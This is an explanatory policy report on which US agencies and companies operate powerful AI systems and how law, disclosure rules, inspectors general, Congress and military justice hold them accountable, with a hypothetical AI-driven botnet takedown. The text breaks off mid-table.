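# Which agency operates a powerful AI system, and why it matters for accountability

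## What does it mean to operate an AI system and to answer for it?

An AI model is a computer program that a company or laboratory, called the developer, trains on very large amounts of data. Copies of one model can then run in many places and do different work. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time, called frontier models, now draft paperwork for soldiers, search software for security flaws and write code for private firms. The operator is the organization that runs such a system and decides what to use it for. It is sometimes the developer but often a customer.

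In the United States, where most of the leading developers are, much of the relevant law applies to the operator rather than to the software. A police force, an army, a spy agency and a company each need a different kind of permission to act, and each must account for its actions to different people. For example, Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. By the end of that month, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access to it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps defend government networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Developments Today's *CISA reportedly gains a powerful new cyber AI tool* relayed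 a report from the news site Defense One that CISA got the model in June. These agencies work under different statutes, so a task that is lawful for one can be unlawful for another, even with the same model and instruction.

### The roles in one deployment

Deploying an AI model means putting it to work for a particular set of users, and "operator" is only one of the roles in doing so. On 31 August 2026 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) launched ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot, on GenAI.mil, its internal portal for AI tools. At least four organisations were involved in the deployment.

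OpenAI is the developer, but the owner of the computers is less clear. OpenAI wrote in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the system runs in "authorized government cloud infrastructure" and did not name the owner. The owner could well be another company, since OpenAI offers other government products on Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds, and Microsoft (2025) hosts OpenAI models in a separate cloud for secret government work.

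The Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War, operates GenAI.mil. It has given its Chief Digital and AI Office and its research and engineering office the job of expanding the service. The end users are soldiers, civilian employees and contractors, more than 3 million of whom are eligible. Not all of them have a choice, because the Navy ordered its commands to move to GenAI.mil by the end of April, according to Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026), and it forbids them to enter personal or health information. In September a Pentagon official said the portal had over 2 million users in one week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

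Government agencies can test a model at two points. Before its public release, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) can evaluate it under voluntary agreements with developers. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the latest of these agreements, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that an older one with OpenAI was still in effect. Tests of the deployment itself come later. According to a former defence official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) builds the environment in which the model will run, while the NSA looks for ways that attackers might get in or the model might get out.

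The remaining role is the regulator, an outside body with legal power over the whole arrangement, and it is hard to find one here. DISA, which authorises cloud services for military use, and the NSA are both part of the Pentagon, so one department runs the system, sets its security standard and probes it for weaknesses. The security testing may be excellent, because these people know the threats, but any independent check has to come from outside the department.

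The line between developer and operator can move, too. Anthropic wanted contract terms that would keep its models out of mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When the talks failed, the Pentagon labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" and ordered staff to purge its products from national security systems. A federal district judge ruled in August 2026 that the government's actions were "illegal and baseless" (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). A second case was still before an appeals court in September, by which time the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other developers' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). So a developer can try to limit use by contract, and an operator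 that dislikes the limits can switch developers. Yet during the same dispute, Anthropic's engineers were reportedly working alongside NSA officials, showing them how to use Mythos and building custom applications for cyber operations (Curry, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*). If so, the developer's staff were doing part of the operator's work.

### What accountability means

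People often use "accountability" as little more than a word of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, complained that it had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or even a journalist. For AI systems, the actor is usually the operator, and a forum with the power to question and judge the operator is an overseer.

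A press release does not meet the definition, because its author chooses what to include and no particular forum can respond. Consequences must be possible, but they need not be imposed every time or be legal penalties. A forced resignation counts. Someone other than the forum can impose them. Bovens gives the example of the audit office, which can expose waste but must usually leave it to parliament to press the minister.

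The Pentagon provides a current example of that last kind. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the office charged since 2022 with overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). The auditors can publish that finding and recommend a remedy, but they cannot hire staff for the office. Whether the finding has consequences depends on Congress, which controls the funding.

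Work on AI has largely adopted this definition. *LAAF* and *No One to Blame* (both August 2026) start from it. In *Can AI be Accountable?*, Kun (2025) applies a similar definition to AI itself, requiring that a forum be able to request information, discuss it and impose a sanction. Kun finds that much of today's AI fails this test because people can neither question it properly nor punish it. This seems to me to matter in practice, because a court can fine a company and a president can dismiss an official, but nobody can fine a model or call for its resignation. The duty to explain therefore has to rest on people and organisations.

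It is often unclear which people should answer for an AI system. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to what an organisation does that outsiders cannot tell whom to blame. Suppose an officer uses ChatGPT Mil to draft a supply plan and the plan contains a dangerous error. The fault might lie in OpenAI's training, in the way DISA set up the environment, in the order to use the tool, or with the officer who signed without checking. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to proceed. It can treat the organisation as a single actor, start with the person at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or judge each individual by their own contribution. He finds picking any member hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt. Starting with the operator is a version of treating the organisation as one actor, and it means somebody always has to answer. It does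 not excuse the others, and *No One to Blame* uses a wider version in which developers and users also owe explanations.

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with accountability.

Transparency means that information is available. It helps because a forum needs facts, but publishing a document doesn't oblige anyone to read it or respond to it. OpenAI's statement that data on GenAI.mil stays apart from its commercial models is useful transparency, but it becomes part of an account only when somebody with the power to check it can ask for proof.

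Legality is a standard by which a forum may judge conduct. An operator can stay within the law without anyone outside learning what it did, and an operator that breaks the law can still answer for it in full. The phrase "all lawful uses" therefore sets a limit but leaves open who decides whether a given use was lawful.

Control is the power to direct conduct, including in advance, through orders, budgets or a switch that turns a system off. Bovens treats accountability as a mostly retrospective form of control, although officials who expect questions later tend to behave differently beforehand. An AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little human guidance) can finish before any overseer learns that it has started, so the later account depends heavily on the records the operator kept.

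### Five questions

The definition becomes usable as a set of questions to put to any operator:

1. What law permits the operator to act? Without a standard, a forum has nothing to judge by.
2. Whom must the operator tell, and does it have to tell them before or after it acts?
3. Who can inspect the records and the system, and interview the people involved?
4. Who can judge the conduct?
5. What follows a wrong, for the operator and for the people it harmed?

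The order matters because each item on the list depends on those above it. A court with full power to judge an operation may never use that power if no one outside the operator knows the operation took place.

### How Americans find out, and who may ask

Four American institutions come up again and again in the answers, and readers elsewhere may not know them.

Classification is the system by which the US government restricts information whose release could damage national security. Presidents set its rules by executive order. Officials mark material Confidential, Secret or Top Secret according to the damage that disclosure could do, and a reader needs both a clearance at that level and a work-related reason to see it. Much sensitive material is not classified, but staff must still protect it. ChatGPT Mil handles this kind, called "controlled unclassified information". Getting a model approved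 for secret data is much harder, as Breaking Defense (2026) noted. A related legal category, the national security system, covers computers that do intelligence, military or classified work, and exempts them from many civilian rules. The main effect on accountability is that fewer people can see the material. Members of Congress and federal judges can see classified material by virtue of their office, though their staff need clearances. Journalists and the people an operation affects usually cannot see it.

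The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone, American or not, request records from a federal agency. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. One exemption covers properly classified information. Another covers trade secrets and confidential business information, and may apply to records about a vendor's AI model. A requester who is refused can sue. The Act applies to executive agencies, but not to Congress, the courts or private companies.

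An inspector general audits and investigates a single agency, and reports to its head and to Congress. Working inside the agency gives inspectors general access to material that a FOIA requester will never see, but they have no power to punish. They recommend changes and refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. Presidents can also remove the most senior ones, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in one night in January 2025.

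Congress does most of its own oversight through committees, each with its own subject. The armed services committees oversee the Pentagon, and separate House and Senate intelligence committees oversee the spy agencies, largely behind closed doors. A committee can hold hearings, subpoena documents, and write conditions into the laws and budgets an agency depends on. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, controls most of those powers. The ranking member, who leads the minority, can request information but has much less power to compel it. In October 2026, the ranking members of two House committees asked for a closed-door briefing on AI in military operations, including how the government retains AI-related documents, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. Pentagon officials have spoken openly of using AI to write reports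 they owe to Congress, according to Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, so the accounts Congress receives may now come from the systems it wants to ask about.

### Four kinds of operator

A civilian agency, such as the Treasury or the Department of Energy, does the ordinary work of government under statutes that define its tasks. It is usually the easiest of the four for outsiders to watch because most of its records are unclassified, FOIA applies, people it harms can often sue, and the White House budget office sets rules for its use of AI. Much of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon has little bearing on such agencies. Officials wanted them to use Mythos to find weaknesses in the electric grid and the financial system, and Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) pointed out that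 the company's worries about surveillance and autonomous weapons mostly do not arise in non-military work.

The armed forces act under a chain of command that runs from the president through the secretary of defence to commanders in the field. Lawyers and officials use "Title 10", the part of the US legal code on the military, as shorthand for this authority. Soldiers who break the rules can face military courts. The armed forces use AI for both office work and fighting. GenAI.mil is for office work, and officials from both the Pentagon and OpenAI told Nextgov that they did not want its models used in combat. Models for fighting run on separate, classified networks, and the public sees far less of them.

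An intelligence agency, such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), collects and analyses secret information, and its authority is usually called "Title 50". Almost everything it does is classified, so the congressional intelligence committees oversee it on the public's behalf. The CIA may also act abroad while hiding the American role. Lawyers call this covert action, and it requires a written decision by the president, called a finding.

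A private company may do anything the law does not forbid, without needing a statute to authorise it, and it owes explanations mainly to courts, regulators, investors and customers. This leaves it a good deal of discretion. For example, Anthropic itself chose the roughly 40 organisations that first received Mythos and publicly named only 12 of them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). When a company runs a system on a government's behalf, its duties mix with those of the agency that hired it.

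Some agencies fit more than one description. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is a police force that gathers evidence for criminal trials, and it is also a member of the US intelligence community that hunts foreign spies. The NSA is an intelligence agency inside the Pentagon, which is why it was using Mythos while its parent department was blacklisting the developer. The Coast Guard is a military service with police powers, and in peacetime it belongs to the Department of Homeland Security. For hybrids like these, the rules that apply depend on the capacity in which staff were acting at the time, not just on which agency they work for.

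### The botnet case

Removing a botnet is a concrete example for this comparison. A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected with malicious software, or malware, and control remotely, generally without the owners' knowledge. Removing one is now routine. In November 2026 the FBI and its partners, with a court's authorisation, removed malware called Gootloader from more than 100 servers and seized American domain names that the criminals had used, according to the Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Gootloader had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. The partners included foreign police forces, a private foundation, the Army's criminal investigators and the investigative arm of the Pentagon's inspector general, so a body that oversees one operator, the Pentagon, was helping with an operation by another,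 the FBI. Companies also take part. In July the FBI and Google acted together against a network of hijacked devices, as described by Poireault (2026) in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*. Some botnets are very hard to remove. One called Sality lasted 23 years because its machines passed instructions among themselves, which left no central point to attack, according to Kapko (2026) in *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run*.

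Now suppose an AI agent does the work. Criminals control several thousand computers, including home machines, small firms' servers and a few hospital systems. Some are in the United States and the rest are in several other countries. The operator instructs the agent to find every infected computer, enter it, remove the malware and leave everything else alone. Nobody asks the owners first. For each machine, the agent must work out whether the infection is really there, how to get in and what to delete, and it makes these decisions faster than any official could review them individually. If it makes a mistake, an owner may lose files or a server may stop working. The model, the instruction and the list of computers are the same in every version of the case, and only the operator changes.

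*Correction to the paragraph on Kun above: the sentence beginning "This seems to me-free point" is a drafting slip and should read "The practical lesson is simple."*

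## What must a civilian agency disclose?

A civilian agency must disclose a good deal about its use of AI, mostly under laws that are decades older than the technology and apply to whatever the agency does. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, added rules specifically for AI. People can go to court over several of the older duties, but not over OMB's rules, which by their own terms create no rights for the public.

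### Reasons that a court can test

An agency's broadest duty is to have reasons for its decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a person harmed by an agency's final decision can ask a federal court to set it aside as unlawful or "arbitrary". The agency must hand over the material it had when it decided, and the judge assesses the reasons it gave at the time, not ones its lawyers thought of later. This is a problem for an agency that relied on an AI model. According to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a study by the Washington think tank Brookings, staff can trace an odd result from an ordinary database step by step, but they may be unable to explain or reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny somebody a benefit.

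A dispute about tax records illustrates what such a lawsuit can reveal. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) began sharing taxpayers' data with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Four organisations sued in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), and that November a federal judge in Washington suspended the policy. The government appealed. In February 2026 the IRS acknowledged in a court filing that it had mistakenly given ICE personal data on thousands of immigrants, and the judge then found that it had broken privacy law in sharing data on tens of thousands of taxpayers, as Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Violated Privacy Law in ICE Data Sharing, Judge Confirms* (2026) reported.

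But a lawsuit requires a final decision and a person with a concrete injury. Someone whom a model selects for a tax audit may never learn that there is anything to challenge.

### What anyone can ask for

People can request records under FOIA without showing that they were injured or that the agency made a decision. Besides answering requests, agencies must publish their rules in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and post final rulings and frequently requested records online. The Congressional Research Service's *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* (2020) explains that the nine exemptions allow agencies to withhold material but do not require them to.

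The law normally gives an agency 20 working days to respond to a FOIA request. According to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026), simple requests took about 49 days on average in the 2025 fiscal year. Agencies received a record 1.7 million requests and finished the year with 339,671 overdue, 27% more than the year before. In *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), the federal FOIA ombudsman, OGIS, counted 16% fewer full-time FOIA staff across 25 large agencies. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) lost more than a third of its FOIA staff, and its backlog more than doubled.

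Courts sometimes overturn agency policies that limit disclosure. In August 2026 a federal judge struck down an Energy Department policy that could have closed thousands of pending records requests, according to American Oversight (2026), the watchdog group that won the case.

Agencies rarely cite the exemptions for classified information and trade secrets, which made up 0.21% and 0.68% of the exemptions cited in 2025. Personal privacy accounted for about 61%. Little can be inferred about AI from these proportions, because 60% of all requests go to the Department of Homeland Security, many of them from people who want their own immigration files. The exemption for law enforcement techniques, at 23%, is probably the one that matters most for AI. The IRS relied on it when the publisher Tax Analysts requested the "data cards" for the agency's AI models, and on 14 October 2026 a judge ruled partly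 for each side, according to the Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview*.

A requester can also get only what somebody kept. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (August 2026) tells agencies that using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record, a document they must preserve by law. A prompt probably becomes one if staff save it in an agency system and circulate it or use it for official work. Text stored only on the servers of ChatGPT or Claude may not count. Some products let users turn a log of their queries on or off, and the National Archives considers a log that an employee keeps purely for convenience to be a personal file. So two officials could use the same chatbot for the same decision and leave very different documentation.

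### Files about people

The Privacy Act of 1974 covers systems of records, which are files that an agency searches by a person's name or number. Before setting one up, the agency must publish a notice describing the data, the people it concerns, its routine uses, and how to see and correct an entry. Citizens and permanent residents can sue over some violations.

The E-Government Act of 2002 added the privacy impact assessment, an analysis of how a system collects, stores and shares personal information. An agency must complete it before building or buying such a system. In their AI inventories, agencies are asked to link to any public assessment, which is one of the few connections between the older disclosures and the newer ones.

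### Watchdogs inside and outside

The position of inspectors general has weakened. A 2022 law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed, case-specific reasons before removing one. President Trump gave neither when he dismissed about 17 inspectors general on 24 January 2025. Eight sued, and in September 2025 Judge Ana Reyes of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the dismissals broke the law. She declined to reinstate anyone, partly because the president could give notice and dismiss them again 30 days later.

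Congress did little more. Senators Charles Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Judiciary Committee, wrote to ask for the missing reasons, and the Senate went on to confirm successors. The new inspector general at the VA, Cheryl Mason, had advised the department's secretary. A president who skips the notice therefore risks little beyond a finding of illegality. Inspectors general still audit and publish reports, but they now know how easily they can be removed.

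Employees can also disclose information. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids agencies to punish civil servants who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law, gross waste, abuse of authority or a specific danger to public health or safety. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the Office of Special Counsel, which investigates, and then to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which can reverse a dismissal. The president removed the Special Counsel in February 2025, and for several months that year the board had too few members to decide cases. FBI employees use a separate procedure within the Justice Department, and the intelligence agencies have their own.

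The Government Accountability Office (GAO) is safer from this kind of pressure because the president cannot dismiss its head. In *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), GAO judged that OMB's AI guidance did not fully address eight of the ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified. OMB did not comment on the draft GAO sent it.

### OMB's rules for AI

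OMB's main AI rules are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memorandum dated 3 April 2025. It replaced a Biden administration memorandum, and its first aim is to get agencies to use more AI. Every agency must appoint a chief AI officer and publish a compliance plan. The strict requirements apply only to uses that OMB calls high-impact.

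An AI system is high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on certain interests. These include civil rights and privacy, access to housing, credit, jobs or government services, health and safety, and critical infrastructure. A system can be high-impact even if a human oversees the decision. OMB also lists 15 kinds of use that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, the screening of job applicants and, in police work, facial recognition and "use of cyber intrusions". An official who thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing to the chief AI officer.

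Before deploying AI for a high-impact use, the agency must test the system under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment covering its purpose, its data, and its likely effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone who did not help develop the system must comment, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. After launch, the agency must monitor the system, train the staff who use it, maintain suitable human oversight, and collect feedback from users and the public. People affected by a decision should get a timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the AI.

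Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from these practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it annually and publish a summary of the reasons.

Agencies therefore largely judge their own compliance. The chief AI officer, whose job includes promoting AI, also grants the waivers, and the independent reviewer works for the agency under review. OMB is the only outside body with a regular role, and it is also pressing agencies to adopt AI faster.

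### What the inventory reveals

Since 2020, a presidential order has required agencies to keep an inventory of their AI uses, and Congress wrote the requirement into law in 2022, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Agencies send the inventory to OMB every year and publish a version of it. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting*, they can withhold entries or details on the same grounds as under FOIA, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. They can report routine uses, such as drafting documents or generating code, in a collective entry.

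The 2025 edition contained 3,611 uses, 445 of them high-impact, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. The VA, whose inspector general lost his job in January 2025, had 215 of the high-impact uses, close to half the government's total.

Agencies must also answer questions about safeguards for deployed high-impact uses. Brookings found that more than 85% of the inventory entries for these uses lacked some of the required information. This does not prove that the safeguards were missing. Agencies first published their inventories in January 2026, before the April deadline for having the practices in place, and some added detail later. But outsiders have no other convenient way to check whether the safeguards exist. The FBI, for example, listed nine high-impact uses, including facial recognition, and had not finished the required impact assessments,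 according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

Readers learn fairly little even from a complete entry. Most of the safeguard questions are multiple choice. For instance, an agency reports whether it tested a system, but the form has no field for the results.

The label is a second weak point, because agencies apply it to their own systems. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that most of those the Biden rules had classed as risky kept an equivalent label. But 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. One type of system that lost the label helps FBI field offices decide which threats to look at first. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI did not form "the principal basis" for a decision. Only eight uses gained the label.

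Agencies declared that another 110 uses, all in categories presumed high-impact, did not qualify. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to say whether AI is a principal basis, and much easier to say whether it is part of the process. I find this persuasive. A system that ranks a thousand tips so that an agent reads the top twenty has shaped the outcome, even though the agent makes every decision. The category may be narrowing further. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*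 (2026), although OMB's list includes pre-employment screening.

The totals are also hard to interpret. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which it attributed to reporting research projects it had previously left out, not to a jump in use. Brookings put the government's overall growth at 69%, whereas Government Executive calculated 105% from a lower 2024 total. The two also disagree on how many agencies took part (41 versus 56). Some entries have no permanent identifier, so readers can lose track of a system if its name changes from one year to the next.

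### What falls outside the rules

The memorandum's exclusions work in different ways, and it helps to take them one at a time.

The memorandum does not cover AI that is part of a national security system. The exclusion depends on the computer system, not the agency. A civilian department with classified networks, such as Energy, can therefore have to complete an impact assessment for a model on its ordinary network but have no obligations to OMB for the same model on a classified one. Separate policies govern national security systems, the latest being NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of June 2026.

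Intelligence agencies do not have to follow the minimum practices, report waivers or publish an inventory, though OMB encourages them to adopt the practices. The exemption covers "elements" of the intelligence community, and several of these, such as the FBI's intelligence branches, are part of larger civilian bodies.

The Pentagon has a narrower exemption. It does not have to publish an AI inventory or strategy, but the minimum practices still apply to its AI outside national security systems, and it must publish summaries of its waivers. The public could therefore, in principle, learn that the Pentagon waived a safeguard on a system that appears on no public list.

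The least obvious gap comes from a footnote in OMB's memorandum, which takes its definition of an agency from an existing statute. That definition excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, "including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production activities". Nearly all of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are run this way, including Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design nuclear weapons. The laboratories also have some of the most powerful computers in the country. The memorandum does cover AI used "on behalf of" an agency, and the Energy Department reported 340 uses in 2025. But AI that a laboratory uses for its own purposes seems to fall outside it, as does AI that any agency uses purely for research.

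### Offices around the president

For White House offices, the dispute is about whether FOIA applies at all. The Act covers the Executive Office of the President, but courts have long excluded the president's immediate staff and units whose only function is to advise and assist the president. OMB, which issues binding instructions, is subject to FOIA, but most of the offices around it are not.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting operation Elon Musk led in early 2025, has become the test case. President Trump built it out of the US Digital Service, a technology unit within OMB. The government argued that the unit left OMB on 20 January 2025 to report to the White House chief of staff, and so was no longer subject to FOIA, according to a court motion quoted by FOIA Advisor (2025). On that reasoning, a president could exempt a unit from FOIA by moving it to another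 part of the White House.

Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), a watchdog group, sued for the records. In March 2025 Judge Christopher Cooper found that DOGE was probably subject to FOIA and ordered it to preserve its documents. He then allowed discovery, the stage at which one side must give the other evidence, to establish how much power DOGE had. In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the case back with instructions to narrow discovery and said that an office's status could not depend on its "ability to persuade", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Oversight v. U.S. Department of Government Efficiency*. The appeals court cut some of the questions and later ruled unanimously that the remaining discovery could proceed, including sworn testimony from DOGE's acting administrator, according to CREW's *DC Circuit unanimously denies DOGE effort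 to block discovery*.

That testimony is on hold. On 13 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the government's appeal, according to FedScoop's *Supreme Court to decide if DOGE records will stay hidden* (2026). The Court will review the order for limited discovery, according to Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute*, so even a win for CREW may settle only whether it can gather evidence. A ruling will probably come by the summer of 2027, more than two years after CREW sued.

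OMB's AI rules should be easier to apply here, because their definition of an agency expressly includes the Executive Office of the President. But Brookings notes that the inventories leave out AI deployed through DOGE.

### The botnet case: the FBI

If the FBI sends the AI agent after the botnet as part of a criminal investigation, it needs a warrant, because entering a stranger's computer without permission is normally a crime. Since December 2016, a federal rule of criminal procedure has let a single judge authorise remote access to hacked computers across the country if they are in five or more judicial districts. Investigators must show the judge probable cause, under oath, and describe what they will do to the machines. They must also make reasonable efforts to give each owner a copy of the warrant, electronically if necessary. A judge can postpone that notice and seal the papers while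 the operation is under way.

The FBI has done something close to this without an AI agent. In January 2025 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, malware planted by hackers backed by the Chinese government, from about 4,258 computers in the United States. A federal court in Pennsylvania had issued nine warrants, the first in August 2024. The FBI used a delete command already built into the malware, after testing that the command did not otherwise affect the computers. The FBI notified owners through their internet providers, and the court unsealed papers describing the method. French police, who had worked with a private security firm to find the technique, dealt with infected machines elsewhere.

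The PlugX precedent supports the warrant, the delayed notice and the publication, but it gives weaker support for what the agent would do. In that case, the judge approved one command that the FBI had tested and that worked the same way everywhere. An AI agent would choose how to enter each computer and what to delete, so the FBI's application could describe the agent's instructions and limits but not every step it would take. A cautious judge might ask for test results, a list of forbidden actions, or a small first batch. The warrant would not cover the machines abroad, so the FBI would need foreign police to handle those.

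OMB's rules would also apply, because OMB presumes that police use of cyber intrusions is high-impact. The FBI would have to complete a test, an impact assessment and an independent review before launch, unless it obtained a waiver. The public inventory might still omit the details, because agencies can withhold law enforcement techniques. If the FBI treated the operation as counterintelligence, as it plausibly could have with PlugX, its intelligence branches would be exempt from the test, assessment and review.

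The AI agent's log should survive afterwards, since the National Archives considers logs that an agency captures and uses in investigations likely to be federal records. If the agent wiped a small firm's server, the owner, who has the notice and the unsealed papers, can ask the Justice Department's inspector general to investigate and can claim compensation under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The Act covers careless acts by government employees but not harm from policy judgements. An AI agent is not an employee, so the owner would have to show that the people who tested, launched or supervised it were careless. The main evidence would be the log and the test results.

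## Who checks a military operator?

The armed forces answer mainly to their own superiors, and through them to the president and Congress. The owner of a server that the FBI damages gets a notice, can read the court papers and can claim compensation. Someone harmed by a military operation abroad usually has none of these. But soldiers have their own criminal code, under which carelessness on duty can be an offence, and every year Congress rewrites part of the law that governs them.

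### Orders and military law

The chain of command runs from the president through the secretary of defence to the combatant commanders, each of whom directs forces in a region or a field of activity. Central Command, for example, covers the Middle East, and Cyber Command runs operations on computer networks. Commanders answer for what their units do as well as for their own orders. A superior who loses confidence in a commander can remove them without a trial, so consequences can come within days. This check is weaker when the superior who judges the conduct also ordered it.

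The Uniform Code of Military Justice, which Congress passed in 1950, makes it a crime to disobey a lawful order or neglect a duty. Military courts, called courts-martial, try the cases, and a court of civilian judges hears the final military appeals. Troops must refuse orders that are clearly unlawful.

Criminal law is poorly suited to mistakes that many people share. In October 2015 an American aircraft attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people, because the crew and the troops directing them mistook the hospital for a Taliban-held building. The military disciplined 16 people with measures such as reprimands and removal from command, but charged nobody with a crime. An AI system adds another possible source of such mistakes. To convict an officer of neglecting a duty, prosecutors must show what the officer failed to do, and an officer who followed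 the approved procedure and trusted a wrong recommendation may have done everything required.

### The law of war and Directive 3000.09

Under the law of war, forces may aim attacks only at military targets, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect, and must take feasible precautions. Military lawyers called judge advocates advise commanders on these rules. In February 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the most senior lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want "roadblocks" to the president's orders. Lower-ranking lawyers still advise commanders, but they have less reason than before to think they can safely give unwelcome advice.

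Lawyers also review each new weapon for compliance with international law before the Pentagon buys it. They consider the weapon and its normal use, so their approval does not cover any particular attack.

Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy first issued in 2012, adds rules for weapons that act on their own. FAS, a research group that tracks government secrecy, reported at the time that the policy defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once switched on, picks and attacks its own targets with no further human action. The current text, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, dates from January 2023. It requires designers to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve every attack, though people often read it that way. A commander can exercise judgement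 by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to release a weapon that then picks its own targets.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before the weapon goes to the troops. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. Some defensive systems, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles under human supervision, are exempt. If a system's behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning, testers must examine it again. The 2023 revision lengthened the policy from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide officials, but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense.

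The definition leaves out software that only recommends targets. If a program finds a missile launcher in satellite images, ranks it first and passes the coordinates to an officer who approves the strike, the program does not count as an autonomous weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. This would probably bring more of the important decisions under review, since an officer with hundreds of recommendations and little time may approve most of them. It would also give reviewers a much longer queue. A July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, made the more modest proposal of tightening definitions without a wholesale overhaul.

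In June 2026 President Trump ordered the directive revised by 3 September. By early December no reliable report of a new version had appeared, so the 2023 text apparently still applies. The armed services committees should learn of any change even if the Pentagon does not publicise it, because the defence act for 2024 requires the secretary to notify them within 30 days.

### What Congress must be told

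Congress passes a defence authorisation act every year, and the armed services committees write most of it. Because the Pentagon needs the act, the committees can use it to add conditions and demand reports. The act for 2025, for example, requires a report every year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Other statutes require notice to Congress of particular operations.

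| Law | What Congress must hear about | When |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 130f | Lethal or capture operations outside a declared theatre of active armed conflict | In writing, within 48 hours afterwards |
| 10 U.S.C. 395 | Riskier cyber operations against a country or foreign terrorist group that US forces are not openly fighting | In writing, within 48 hours afterwards |
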